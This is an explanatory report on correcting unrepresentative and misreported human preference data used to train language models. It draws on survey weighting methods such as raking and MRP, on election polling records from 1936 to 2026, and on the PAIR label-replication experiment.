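# Survey Weighting and Misreport Correction for Human Preference Data

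## Preference data and the two kinds of survey error

Preference data record which of two or more answers from an AI model a person judged better, or how the person scored them. Developers use these data to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that people like. Raters here are the people who supply the data, whether they are paid annotators, study participants or ordinary users. They are seldom a representative sample of the public, and their recorded judgments don't always match what they think. Opinion pollsters have faced both problems for decades and have developed statistical methods to correct them. Survey weighting makes the responses of under-represented groups count for more. Misreport correction estimates how often recorded responses are wrong, and in which direction, and adjusts for these errors.

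Developers still use human judgments to train current models, though outsiders cannot tell how much. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data. Developers also use AI models for some of the judging, and Nathan Lambert writes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

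### From a choice to a training signal

In an example from *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones; the other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks the explanation, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes, the visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four buttons the visitor can then choose from: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Paid raters often mark the strength of their preference on a scale of five or eight points, which developers commonly reduce to a plain choice before training.

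To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

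The classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing a shortcut. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then have it write pairs of answers, ask raters to choose, and train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the chosen ones come out higher. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, training makes this loss as small as possible:

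$$\ell_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is near zero when the reward model scores the chosen answer far above the other, and grows when it ranks the two in the wrong order. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to its starting version, because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

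Rafailov and colleagues' shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the separate reward model. For any reward function, the language model that does best in the last stage has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving that relation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

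where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. That factor would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

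Neither loss contains the rater. Every comparison counts once, so someone who supplies 500 of them has a hundred times the influence of someone who supplies five. A weight, the number that fixes how much one rater's answers count, enters as a multiplier in front of the loss. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, write it this way for rater $i$, with weight $w_i$ and $N_i$ comparisons:

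$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j \text{ by } i} \ell_j$$

Either loss can be used as $\ell_j$. Dividing by $N_i$ gives each person equal influence, which $w_i$ then raises or lowers. Because training runs on small batches, each batch's weighted loss is also divided by the batch's total weight, so multiplying all the weights by ten would change nothing. In the three-stage procedure, the weight applies only to the reward model's training and affects the language model indirectly, through the reward model's scores. In DPO, it applies directly to the language model's training.

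To see how weighting works, suppose many raters judge the same pair of responses, A and B. Raters under 40 make up 80% of the pool, and 70% of them prefer A, compared with 30% of older raters. The pooled share for A is therefore 62%. The reward-model loss is smallest when the predicted probability that a rater prefers A equals that share, which requires A's score to be 0.49 higher than B's. If the two age groups are equally large in the target population (the people whose views the data should represent), weighting reduces A's share to 50% and the score gap to zero.

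### Who answers, and whether the answer is right

That example assumed that every rater reported a real preference. Survey researchers use the total survey error framework to separate errors of representation, which concern whom the researcher talks to, from errors of measurement, which concern what the researcher learns from the conversation (*Bit by Bit*, *The total survey error framework*). Either bad sampling or bad questions alone will give bad estimates. The framework also separates bias, which is systematic error, from variance, which is random error. A method with a little bias may give estimates closer to the truth than an unbiased one whose results vary widely. Weighting often requires a choice between lower bias and lower variance, because it makes an estimate depend on fewer people.

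The raters for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, are an example of representation error. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the group as "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them. It also raises the idea of giving some raters more weight based on their stake in a text rather than their share of the population. If a text disproportionately affects a minority group, for example, the preferences of that group's members might count for more.

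Measurement error can arise even when the raters stay the same. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, describe an experiment that tested five screen designs for labelling tweets. The share of tweets labelled offensive ranged from 52% to 59% depending on the design. Adjusting for the raters' age or education would not remove a difference like this.

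Pollsters use different tools for the two kinds of error. Raking and multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) adjust for who answered, while list experiments and randomised response hide each person's answer so that they can answer truthfully.

### How a recorded answer goes wrong

A misreport is a recorded answer that differs systematically from the rater's actual judgment. Several quite different things produce one.

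A rater may choose an answer to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. For example, someone who finds a crude joke funnier than a polite refusal might still mark the refusal as better because they know an employer can read the record.

Other raters do not try. Survey respondents pick the first acceptable option, or learn to say "no" because "yes" brings follow-up questions. A rater who must justify every "harmful" label has a similar incentive to avoid that label. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) examined how the leaderboard would change if some of 55,000 published Chatbot Arena votes had been random. With 10% random votes, two of the three models they tracked moved five places, one up and one down. They could not estimate how many real visitors vote randomly.

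Having no opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude, looks much the same in the data but has a different cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conscientious rater who must choose between two routine greetings and may have no preference to report. Such a rater can choose "tie" on Chatbot Arena but has no neutral option on a scale with an even number of points.

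Honest mistakes fit the definition of a misreport only loosely, since the rater may be accurately reporting a wrong belief. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split labelling error into item difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies, and moment-to-moment variation. In their example, a rater without medical expertise twice sees the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures and labels it false both times. The same rater labels a true claim about Venus correctly the first time and wrongly the second, because of tiredness or distraction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that such changes in a rater's condition distort labels systematically and that the distortion carries over into the trained model.

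Finally, some people lie on purpose. A developer who wants a model to climb a public leaderboard can vote for it whatever it wrote.

The distinctions matter because the errors need different remedies. Privacy may help a rater who is embarrassed, but it won't change the label of one who is wrong about vitamin D. The errors also affect the reward model differently. Suppose 55% of raters truly prefer A, which is a score gap of 0.20 under the Bradley–Terry model. If one label in ten flips at random, the recorded share falls to 54%. The gap shrinks, but A stays ahead, as it would at any rate of random flipping below one half. Now suppose instead that one in five of those who prefer A report B to look good, and nobody errs the other way. The recorded share falls to 44%, the gap becomes −0.24, and the reward model learns the wrong order. Collecting more data with the same bias would only make the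 wrong estimate more precise.

### Labels that follow a guideline

All of this assumes that raters were asked for their opinions, but paid raters often were not. Ouyang and colleagues wrote instructions for their contractors and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledged that this aligned the model partly to their own preferences. They told raters to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty), and suspected this was partly why the finished model hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers.

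When raters label according to a guideline, a label is right if the rater applied the guideline correctly. A contractor who prefers the blunt answer but marks the cautious one, as the guideline requires, has done the job, and a method that recovered the contractor's private view would produce something the developer didn't ask for. The case for matching raters to the population is also weaker, since a task with a fixed standard may need expertise more than a cross-section of the public. Chew and colleagues make a related distinction between tasks with one shared truth and tasks in which each rater has their own.

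Few guidelines settle every case, however. Ouyang and colleagues screened and instructed their contractors, who still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that some tasks depended on value judgments that a contractor's background could influence. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Much preference data therefore reflects both the instructions raters received and their own opinions, and anyone who wants to correct it has to decide which of the two they are trying to measure.

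### The proposal to treat labelling as a survey

The effort to apply survey methods to training data took shape with the position paper *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*. In it, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argued that a labelling task resembles a web survey, and that both need accurate answers and participants who represent the relevant population.

To study accuracy, they started from a four-step account of how people answer questions. A respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms a judgment, and maps it onto the available options. Errors can occur at every step, and from this they derived hypotheses about wording, item order, worked examples and "don't know" buttons. Some of these hypotheses already had support, partly from experiments that Eckman and Kreuter had run with other colleagues. In one, splitting a question about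 tweets across two screens led raters to flag more hate speech, and models trained on those labels performed better. In another, fewer than 3% of raters used a "don't know" option, and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

On representation, they worry that people's willingness to do labelling work may be correlated with the labels they give. They imagine a cyclist, annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who is keener than most people to label photographs of possible violations and also more likely to see a violation in them. Developers could recruit a broader pool of raters, train raters to label more uniformly, or apply weights. Pollsters would not want to train respondents this way, because polls are meant to measure differences of opinion.

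The position paper reported no new experiment and left the usefulness of weighting for machine learning to future work. It warned that weighting can succeed only if developers record the characteristics that affect both participation and labels, and that some crowdworkers give false demographic details. To reduce inaccurate labels, it recommended better collection, such as pretesting instructions, timing responses and planting items with known answers, but it offered no formula for correcting labels already collected. Most of its evidence came from tweets, images and online comments. It was reasonable to suspect that preference comparisons would suffer more because they are matters of opinion, but this had not been directly tested. Two years later, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter wrote that machine-learning researchers "typically don't" handle unrepresentative samples.

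### An average and a function

Survey weighting is harder to apply to preference data than to polls because preference data rarely include many answers to the same question. A pollster puts the same questions to a thousand people to estimate a few population averages, such as the share who support a policy. Each average rests on hundreds of answers, and anyone can work out by hand how a weight shifts it. In contrast, most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, for cost reasons, and large labelling projects typically collect about three labels per item. When a pair has only one rater, there is no share to adjust, and the rater's weight only changes how much that judgment counts relative to judgments of other pairs.

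Training also differs from a survey in its aim, which is to produce a function that can score any answer to any prompt, including prompts that no rater saw. According to Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, survey researchers want an unbiased estimate and data that match the true frequencies in the population, whereas machine-learning researchers want good predictions on new cases and may deliberately oversample rare ones. Weighting the loss affects scores on new cases only through what the network generalises from the cases in its training data. The last stage of training then optimises for the answers with the highest scores. It remains unclear whether a correction that accurately estimates a population's average opinion also makes those scores accurate.

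## How election polls correct their samples, and how well it works

Elections are the best available test of survey weighting, because the vote count later shows how large each poll's error was. Preference data have no such check, since nobody knows what share of the public would prefer one chatbot answer to another. The record of election polls is therefore some of the best evidence on how far to trust the same corrections when the respondents are raters.

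### Raking a pool of 100 raters

Raking adjusts weights one trait at a time, repeatedly, until the weighted sample matches the population on every trait. It is the most common weighting method in public opinion surveys, according to the Pew Research Center study *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018). Suppose a developer has 100 raters, of whom 70 are young and 70 have a degree. In the target population, 40% of people are young and 40% have a degree. The table shows the total weight of each group after each step.

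| | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in the pool | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Pass 1, after age | 28.6 | 11.4 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Pass 1, after education | 16.7 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 38.2 |
| Pass 2, after age | 17.3 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 37.2 |
| Pass 2, after education | 17.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 37.3 |
| Final weight per rater | 0.35 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 3.73 |

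Young raters should carry 40% of the weight but make up 70% of the pool, so the first step multiplies their weights by 40/70, or 0.57, and older raters' weights by 60/30, or 2. The age shares now match their targets, but people with degrees carry 69% of the weight. The education step multiplies their weights by 0.58 and everyone else's by 1.91. This corrects the education shares but pushes the older share slightly too high, to 61.5%. The second pass repeats both adjustments with factors much closer to 1 and leaves the older share within 0.01 percentage points of its 60% target.

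Raking needs only the population total for each trait. Poststratification, in its simplest form, needs the population share of every cell (each combination of traits) and divides it by the cell's share of the sample. If census data showed that 40% of the population were older people without degrees, poststratification would give each of the ten such raters a weight of 4. Raking gave 3.73 because it didn't use that combination's population share, and so kept the link between age and education in the pool. Many sets of weights would meet the two targets, and *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) shows that raking produces the most even of them.

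Even the most even set can be very uneven. An older rater without a degree now counts nearly eleven times as much as a young graduate, and ten people carry 37% of the total weight. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size gives the number of equally weighted people who would provide the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{196.6} \approx 51$$

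After weighting, the 100 raters the developer paid give only as much precision as 51 unweighted raters would. For an opinion that splits the pool evenly, the margin of error grows from about ±10 points to about ±14. The formula is a rule of thumb because it assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers, but it shows why pollsters often limit how large a weight can get. Barratt and colleagues give the example of keeping every weight between half and twice the average. In this pool, no weights within those limits would meet both targets, so the weighted pool would still be somewhat too young or too educated.

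### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Adding traits makes the problem worse. Four traits with four categories each produce 256 cells, most of which would be empty in a pool of 100. Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) uses a statistical model to estimate opinion in every cell, including those with few or no respondents, and then averages the estimates, weighting each by its cell's share of the population.

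The model starts from the idea that a small group's raw average is unreliable. If a cell is evenly split between answers A and B, four raters drawn from it will all choose A one time in sixteen. With thousands of cells, many will look unanimous by chance. A multilevel model pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when there are fewer people. In a simplified version, the estimate for cell $j$ with $n_j$ raters is

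$$\hat y_j = \bar y + \frac{n_j}{n_j + k}\,(\bar y_j - \bar y)$$

where $\bar y_j$ is the cell's raw share, $\bar y$ the overall share, and $k$ the variance of individual answers within a cell divided by the variance of true opinion between cells. If true shares typically differ from the average by 10 points, $k$ is about 25. Suppose the overall share for A is 50%. Four raters who all choose A then yield an estimate of 57% for their cell rather than 100%. A cell with 100 raters, 70% of whom choose A, yields 66%. The data determine $k$: if cells differ a lot, the model pulls them in less.

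Real MRP models apply this pull to traits rather than to whole cells. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, estimated support for Barack Obama in 2012, among people who backed one of the two main candidates, with a model of this form:

$$\Pr(\text{Obama}) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 v_{\text{state}} + b^{\text{state}} + b^{\text{sex}} + b^{\text{age}} + \dots\big), \qquad b^{\text{age}} \sim N(0, \eta^2_{\text{age}})$$

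Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and $v_{\text{state}}$ is Obama's share in the respondent's state four years earlier. Each category of each trait, such as people over 65, has its own coefficient, which the model pulls towards zero unless the data support a larger value. An estimate for older women in Ohio therefore also uses the answers of older men, younger women and other Ohioans. Statisticians describe this as small cells borrowing strength from others.

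The final step is a population-weighted sum, with $N_j$ the number of people in cell $j$:

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_j N_j\, \hat y_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

The same cell estimates can serve several target populations. To estimate opinion among women, a pollster sums over women's cells only.

*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) measured how much partial pooling helps. Kim repeatedly drew small samples from a Korean survey of media use and used them to estimate the full survey's figures for 14 groups defined by sex and age. With 100 respondents, the multilevel model was as accurate as raw group averages with about 400. At the smallest sample sizes, raking sometimes could not match its targets. However, the model's uncertainty ranges were too narrow and became less reliable as samples grew. Kim also cites earlier work by Buttice and Highton on 89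 political issues, which found that MRP's advantage depended on strong predictors of opinion and an adequate sample.

### The Xbox poll

For 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, Wang and colleagues ran an opt-in poll on the Xbox gaming platform, collecting 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. The sample differed sharply from the electorate. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, although he lost the election.

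Before their first poll, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Combining these produced 176,256 cells, with an average of about two respondents each. Because the census does not record party or ideology, the researchers took the cell sizes from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. They did not use the 2012 exit poll because a forecaster could not have had it before the election.

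On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 points from the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, half the estimates were within 1.8 points of the results. The method worked even for women over 65, a group unlikely to use gaming consoles. The Xbox estimate of their support for Obama was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

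Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) also used the Xbox data to identify an error that ordinary polls often miss. After adjusting for party affiliation, they found that much of the apparent movement during the campaign came from changes in who answered. Gelman, who worked on both Xbox papers, says that supporters become more willing to take surveys when their candidate is doing well, which makes a small change in opinion look like a large one.

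Much of this success probably came from two of the eight variables, party and past vote, which predict a presidential vote extremely well. A rater's past vote is probably a much weaker predictor of which of two explanations of photosynthesis they prefer. To get similar results with preference data, researchers would need to find traits that predict raters' preferences nearly as well, record them for every rater, and know how common they are in the target population.

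### Choosing the variables

In a study for Pew, Mercer and colleagues tested corrections on less predictable answers. They collected more than 30,000 interviews through three companies that recruit volunteers online. On 24 questions, they compared the unweighted answers with figures from high-quality federal surveys and found an average error of 8.4 percentage points. They then tried raking and two more elaborate methods, matching and propensity weighting, alone and in combination, on samples of 2,000 to 8,000. Matching keeps the respondents who most resemble members of a representative sample, and propensity weighting uses a model of who ends up in the survey.

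Even the best procedure removed only about 30% of the average error, leaving at least 6 points. Adding four politically relevant variables, such as party and voter registration, to the usual demographics removed 1.4 points more than demographics alone. Replacing raking with a more complex method never removed more than an additional 0.3 points. The extra variables helped most on questions about political engagement, where the error fell from 22.3 points to 10.6. They made little difference to questions about family composition and slightly increased the error on those about personal finance. This matters for preference data because prompts range from political arguments to broken code, and a variable that reduces error on one kind may not help with another.

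The study did not test MRP, which requires a separate model for each question. In a reply, *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), Gelman agreed with most of the study but argued that complex methods can still make a big difference because they let a pollster adjust for more variables. The two positions are compatible. Raking on many traits at once produces extreme weights or fails, while a multilevel model can include them. The model helps much less if the extra variables are unavailable.

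### When people in the same cell differ

Every weighting method works only if the people in a cell who answer the poll think like those who don't. Giving the cell its correct share of the total then fixes the estimate. If the people who answer are unusual for their group, weighting amplifies their views instead. Wang and colleagues note that the condition is reasonable only when cells are narrow, which is why they wanted so many cells.

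Weighting can make an estimate much worse, as the pool of 100 raters shows. Suppose 70% of young graduates in the pool prefer answer A, as do 60% of young raters without degrees, 40% of older graduates and 30% of older raters without degrees. The unweighted share for A is 58%, and the weights from the table reduce it to 46%. Now suppose that the ten older raters without degrees joined because they enjoy technology, and that 60% of older people without degrees in the population prefer A. If the other groups are typical and the raked shares are right, the true figure is 57%. The unweighted estimate was close by luck, and weighting made it 11 points too low.

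This is opinion-dependent nonresponse, where people who answer think differently from those who don't, even within a cell. The course notes *Advanced Topics in Weighting* explain why it is hard to remove. A pollster can ask respondents how conservative they are, but nobody knows how many people in the population hold each ideology, so there is no target to weight towards. Some causes of nonresponse are even harder to measure. For example, surveys find implausibly high election turnout, partly because people falsely claim to have voted and partly because whatever makes people vote also makes them answer surveys.

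### Why a larger sample does not help

In 1936, as Wang and colleagues recount, the magazine *Literary Digest* received over two million responses to a mail survey and predicted that Alf Landon would easily defeat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. The magazine had mostly reached its own subscribers and people who owned cars or telephones.

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that explains why so many responses were of so little use. Let $Y$ be an opinion, and let $R$ equal 1 for people who answer and 0 for people who don't. If a fraction $f$ of the population answers, then the error of the unweighted average is exactly

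$$\bar Y_{\text{sample}} - \bar Y_{\text{population}} = \rho_{R,Y} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y$$

The first factor is the correlation between answering and opinion, the second depends on the fraction $f$ of the population that the survey reached, and the third is the spread of opinion. The formula follows because the error equals the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ divided by $f$. That covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. $R$ equals 1 for a fraction $f$ of people and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$.

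In a random sample the correlation is zero apart from chance, and chance makes it extremely small in a large population. When people choose whether to answer, the correlation need not shrink as more of them do. The sample then has to be a large fraction of the population, and not just a large number, before the error becomes small. Setting the squared error equal to that of a random sample gives another effective sample size, which includes bias as well as the loss from uneven weights:

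$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho_{R,Y}^2}$$

Meng applied this to the 2016 US election. If polls together collected about 2.3 million answers, equal to 1% of eligible voters, a correlation of only 0.005, positive or negative, would reduce their accuracy to that of a random sample of about 400 people.

Five years later, researchers could check surveys of COVID-19 vaccination directly against the US government's count of doses. Valerie Bradley, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, published the comparison in *Nature* in 2021. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and in May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14 points. A poll by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000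 responses from a carefully recruited panel, came much closer.

Both large surveys had already weighted their data. A rough calculation with Meng's identity shows that even a small remaining correlation could produce a large error. There are about 250 million American adults, so the Facebook survey reached one in a thousand each week, and the identity's middle factor is about 32. The spread of a yes-or-no answer near 50% is 0.5. An error of 17 points therefore requires a correlation of only about 0.011. With an error that large, 250,000 responses are about as informative as nine from a random sample. The published analysis also put the effective sample size below ten. The surveys' official margins of error were tiny because they measure only the variation that a larger sample reduces.

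Mercer and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale. When they increased their samples from 2,000 to 8,000, the average margin of error fell from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3. A company that collects ratings from millions of chatbot users may therefore get a very precise estimate that is still biased.

### Election polls from 2016 to 2024

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, has reviewed the polling in each recent presidential election. Its latest review, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), compared polls from the last two weeks of each campaign with the results. It measured error on the margin between the two main candidates. If a poll shows a candidate ahead by 2 points and that candidate wins by 6, the error is 4 points. The average error was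 5.2 points in 2016, 5.3 in 2020 and 3.3 in 2024. On average, polls overstated the Democrats' margin in all three years, by 3.1, 4.6 and 2.7 points.

AAPOR's reviewers found both a late swing to Donald Trump and a weighting mistake in the 2016 polls. College graduates were more likely than other people to answer polls and to support Hillary Clinton, but many pollsters had not adjusted for education. Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* reports that just over half of national polls and 37% of state polls were weighted by education late in the 2016 campaign. By 2024, 83% of national polls were.

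But the polls did worse in 2020, when pollsters had already been warned about weighting by education. It was their worst performance since 1980, according to Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*. AAPOR's reviewers ruled out a late swing and missing education weights as the main causes. They suspected that Trump supporters were less likely to take part than otherwise similar people, but said they could not confirm this with the available data. Researchers have used list experiments to test an older theory, that "shy" Trump voters took part but concealed their choice. Pew Research Center's *Confronting 2016 and 2020 Polling Limitations* (2021) reported that Pew's own survey panel had come to depend more on weighting to represent Republicans. Such weighting works only if the Republicans who stay on the panel resemble those who leave or never join.

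Pollsters responded by weighting directly on politics, using party affiliation or the vote people remember casting in the previous election. About a quarter of national polls did this in 2016 and almost 70% in 2024. Kennedy (2026) reports in *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* that the practice has made polls modestly more accurate. Pasek and colleagues explain why it looks promising. Most people voted in 2024 as they had in 2020, so a pollster who knew exactly who would turn out and how those people had voted before could have predicted the result almost perfectly. In practice, pollsters must rely on people's memories and guess how the electorate will change, and the benefit varied from poll to poll.

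The 2024 review also found errors that the good overall result had hidden. Within Republican-leaning areas, polls still reached too few Republicans relative to Democrats, so weighting by area could not fix the shortage. Polls overstated Hispanic support for Kamala Harris, and they disagreed widely about how particular groups were voting even when they agreed about the overall race. Weighting on past vote pulls the total towards a plausible figure but doesn't guarantee that the estimates for each group are right. A developer who checked only a pool's average preference could miss similar errors, which matter because a reward model also learns from the preferences within each group.

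### The 2026 midterms

Because Trump had again outperformed the polls in 2024, Pew Research Center added past vote to its own weighting the following June, as described in *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*. Many pollsters went into the November 2026 midterms worried mainly about missing Republicans. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) concluded that the polls instead generally understated the size of the Democratic victory, though they correctly showed that Democrats would win.

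*The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical error of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. Polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the national House vote, while the actual result was on course to be a Democratic win by about 14. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compares five pollsters in six close Senate races and finds average errors from 2.1 to 7.2 points. Every error of more than 5 points understated the Democrat.

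In *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, the journalist Neal Rothschild (2026) asked whether the industry's corrections for earlier errors had contributed to the midterm error. They could have done so in at least two ways.

Weighting a poll by how people say they voted last time can introduce error if they misreport that vote. Before the election, Nuttycombe and Foley argued in *Total Recall Bias* that a disproportionate number of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 no longer said so. These were mostly younger, non-white and infrequent voters who were disaffected with politics and unhappy with Trump's performance in office. For example, a perfectly representative sample of 100 voters might include 50 who backed Trump and 50 who backed Harris. If five of the Trump voters regret it, tell the pollster they voted for Harris, and now intend to vote for a Democrat, while everyone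 else sticks with their party, Democrats lead by 55 to 45. But only 45 people say they voted for Trump, so the pollster weights them up to 50 and reports a tie. Nuttycombe and Foley estimated that the real effect would be much smaller, at one or two points.

The other involves turnout. Morris, who runs a poll himself, blames most of the error on pollsters' models of who is likely to vote. The models that relied most on people's past voting seem to have done worst. He weighted the adults in his own poll to match the 2024 result, so as a group they had favoured Trump by 1.5 points. Those who said they would definitely vote had favoured Harris by 5.2 points, very close to the figure of about 5 in a separate survey of people who voted in 2026. He argues that if Democrats had been refusing to answer, the sample should have looked too Republican. Keeter reports that Democratic supporters were in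 fact more likely than Republicans to take surveys.

On this account, pollsters reached the right people but weighted them towards the wrong target population. Morris's evidence is suggestive, but it comes mainly from one poll, which had Democrats ahead by 12 points and so missed by less than most. He also compared two surveys that presumably both relied on voters' memories of their 2024 vote, so the comparison would not detect former Trump voters who concealed their vote in both. Morris acknowledges that comparing samples by remembered vote would miss some kinds of nonresponse, such as a shortage of Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats. He therefore checked for this shortage and found that 9% of the Trump voters in his poll who said they would definitely vote backed Democrats, compared with 7% in the separate survey.

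## Reweighting labels to match a population: the PAIR experiment and what networks do with weights

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter's position paper left open whether weighting would help machine learning. A year later, in 2025, all three tested it with Ma and other colleagues in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They simulated an unrepresentative pool of raters, corrected it by copying labels (Population-Aligned Instance Replication, or PAIR), and trained language models on the result. The correction partly worked, but the conditions favoured weighting. Other research has found that weights can lose their effect when a network trains for long enough.

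### Copying labels until the pool matches

PAIR starts with poststratification, so each rater's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. It then rounds each weight to a whole number and includes each label in the training data that many times. In the paper's example, two thirds of the pool are type A raters and one third are type B, while the population is half and half, so the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 keeps their ratio and gives 1 and 2, so each type A label appears once in the training data and each type B label appears twice.

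Most weights are not whole numbers. In the pool of 100 raters from the previous section, raking gave weights from 0.35 to 3.73. Rounding these directly would give the young graduates a weight of zero, deleting half the pool. If the developer first scales the weights so that the smallest is 1, they round to 1, 3, 3 and 11. The enlarged pool is then about 39% young and 39% graduates, close to the 40% targets, but the training data have grown 2.8-fold. Copying labels also adds no new opinions. In the paper's example, it turns nine labels into twelve, but the effective sample size is eight.

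### The simulation

The researchers started with 3,000 English tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and for hate speech. They kept 12 labels per tweet and treated the share of "yes" labels as a baseline probability. They then invented two types of rater. Type A raters were less likely than the baseline to call a tweet offensive, and type B raters were more likely to, by the same number of percentage points. This bias ranged from 5 to 30 points, and the simulated population had equal numbers of each type. For each level of bias, the researchers generated four datasets:

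| Dataset | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Unbalanced, full size | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 12 |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on 2,000 of the tweets for five epochs (passes through the data). They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models on 500 other tweets.

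One of the two measures was calibration, here the difference between the model's average predicted probability over all test tweets and the average share of people who flagged them. The other was F1, which scores yes-or-no predictions by combining the share of tweets flagged by the model that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flags.

For offensive language, PAIR restored calibration. Models trained on the adjusted data did about as well as those trained on representative data at every level of bias, while models trained on unbalanced data had errors that grew with the bias. The design determines how far the unbalanced labels fall below the population average. Suppose a tweet's baseline is 50% and the bias is 30 points. Type A raters flag it 20% of the time and type B raters 80%, so a balanced pool averages 50%. The smaller unbalanced dataset, with twice as many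 type A labels as type B, averages 40%, and the full-size one, with three times as many, averages 35%. The shortfall is a third of the bias in the smaller dataset and half of it in the full-size one, unless a probability reaches 0 or 1.

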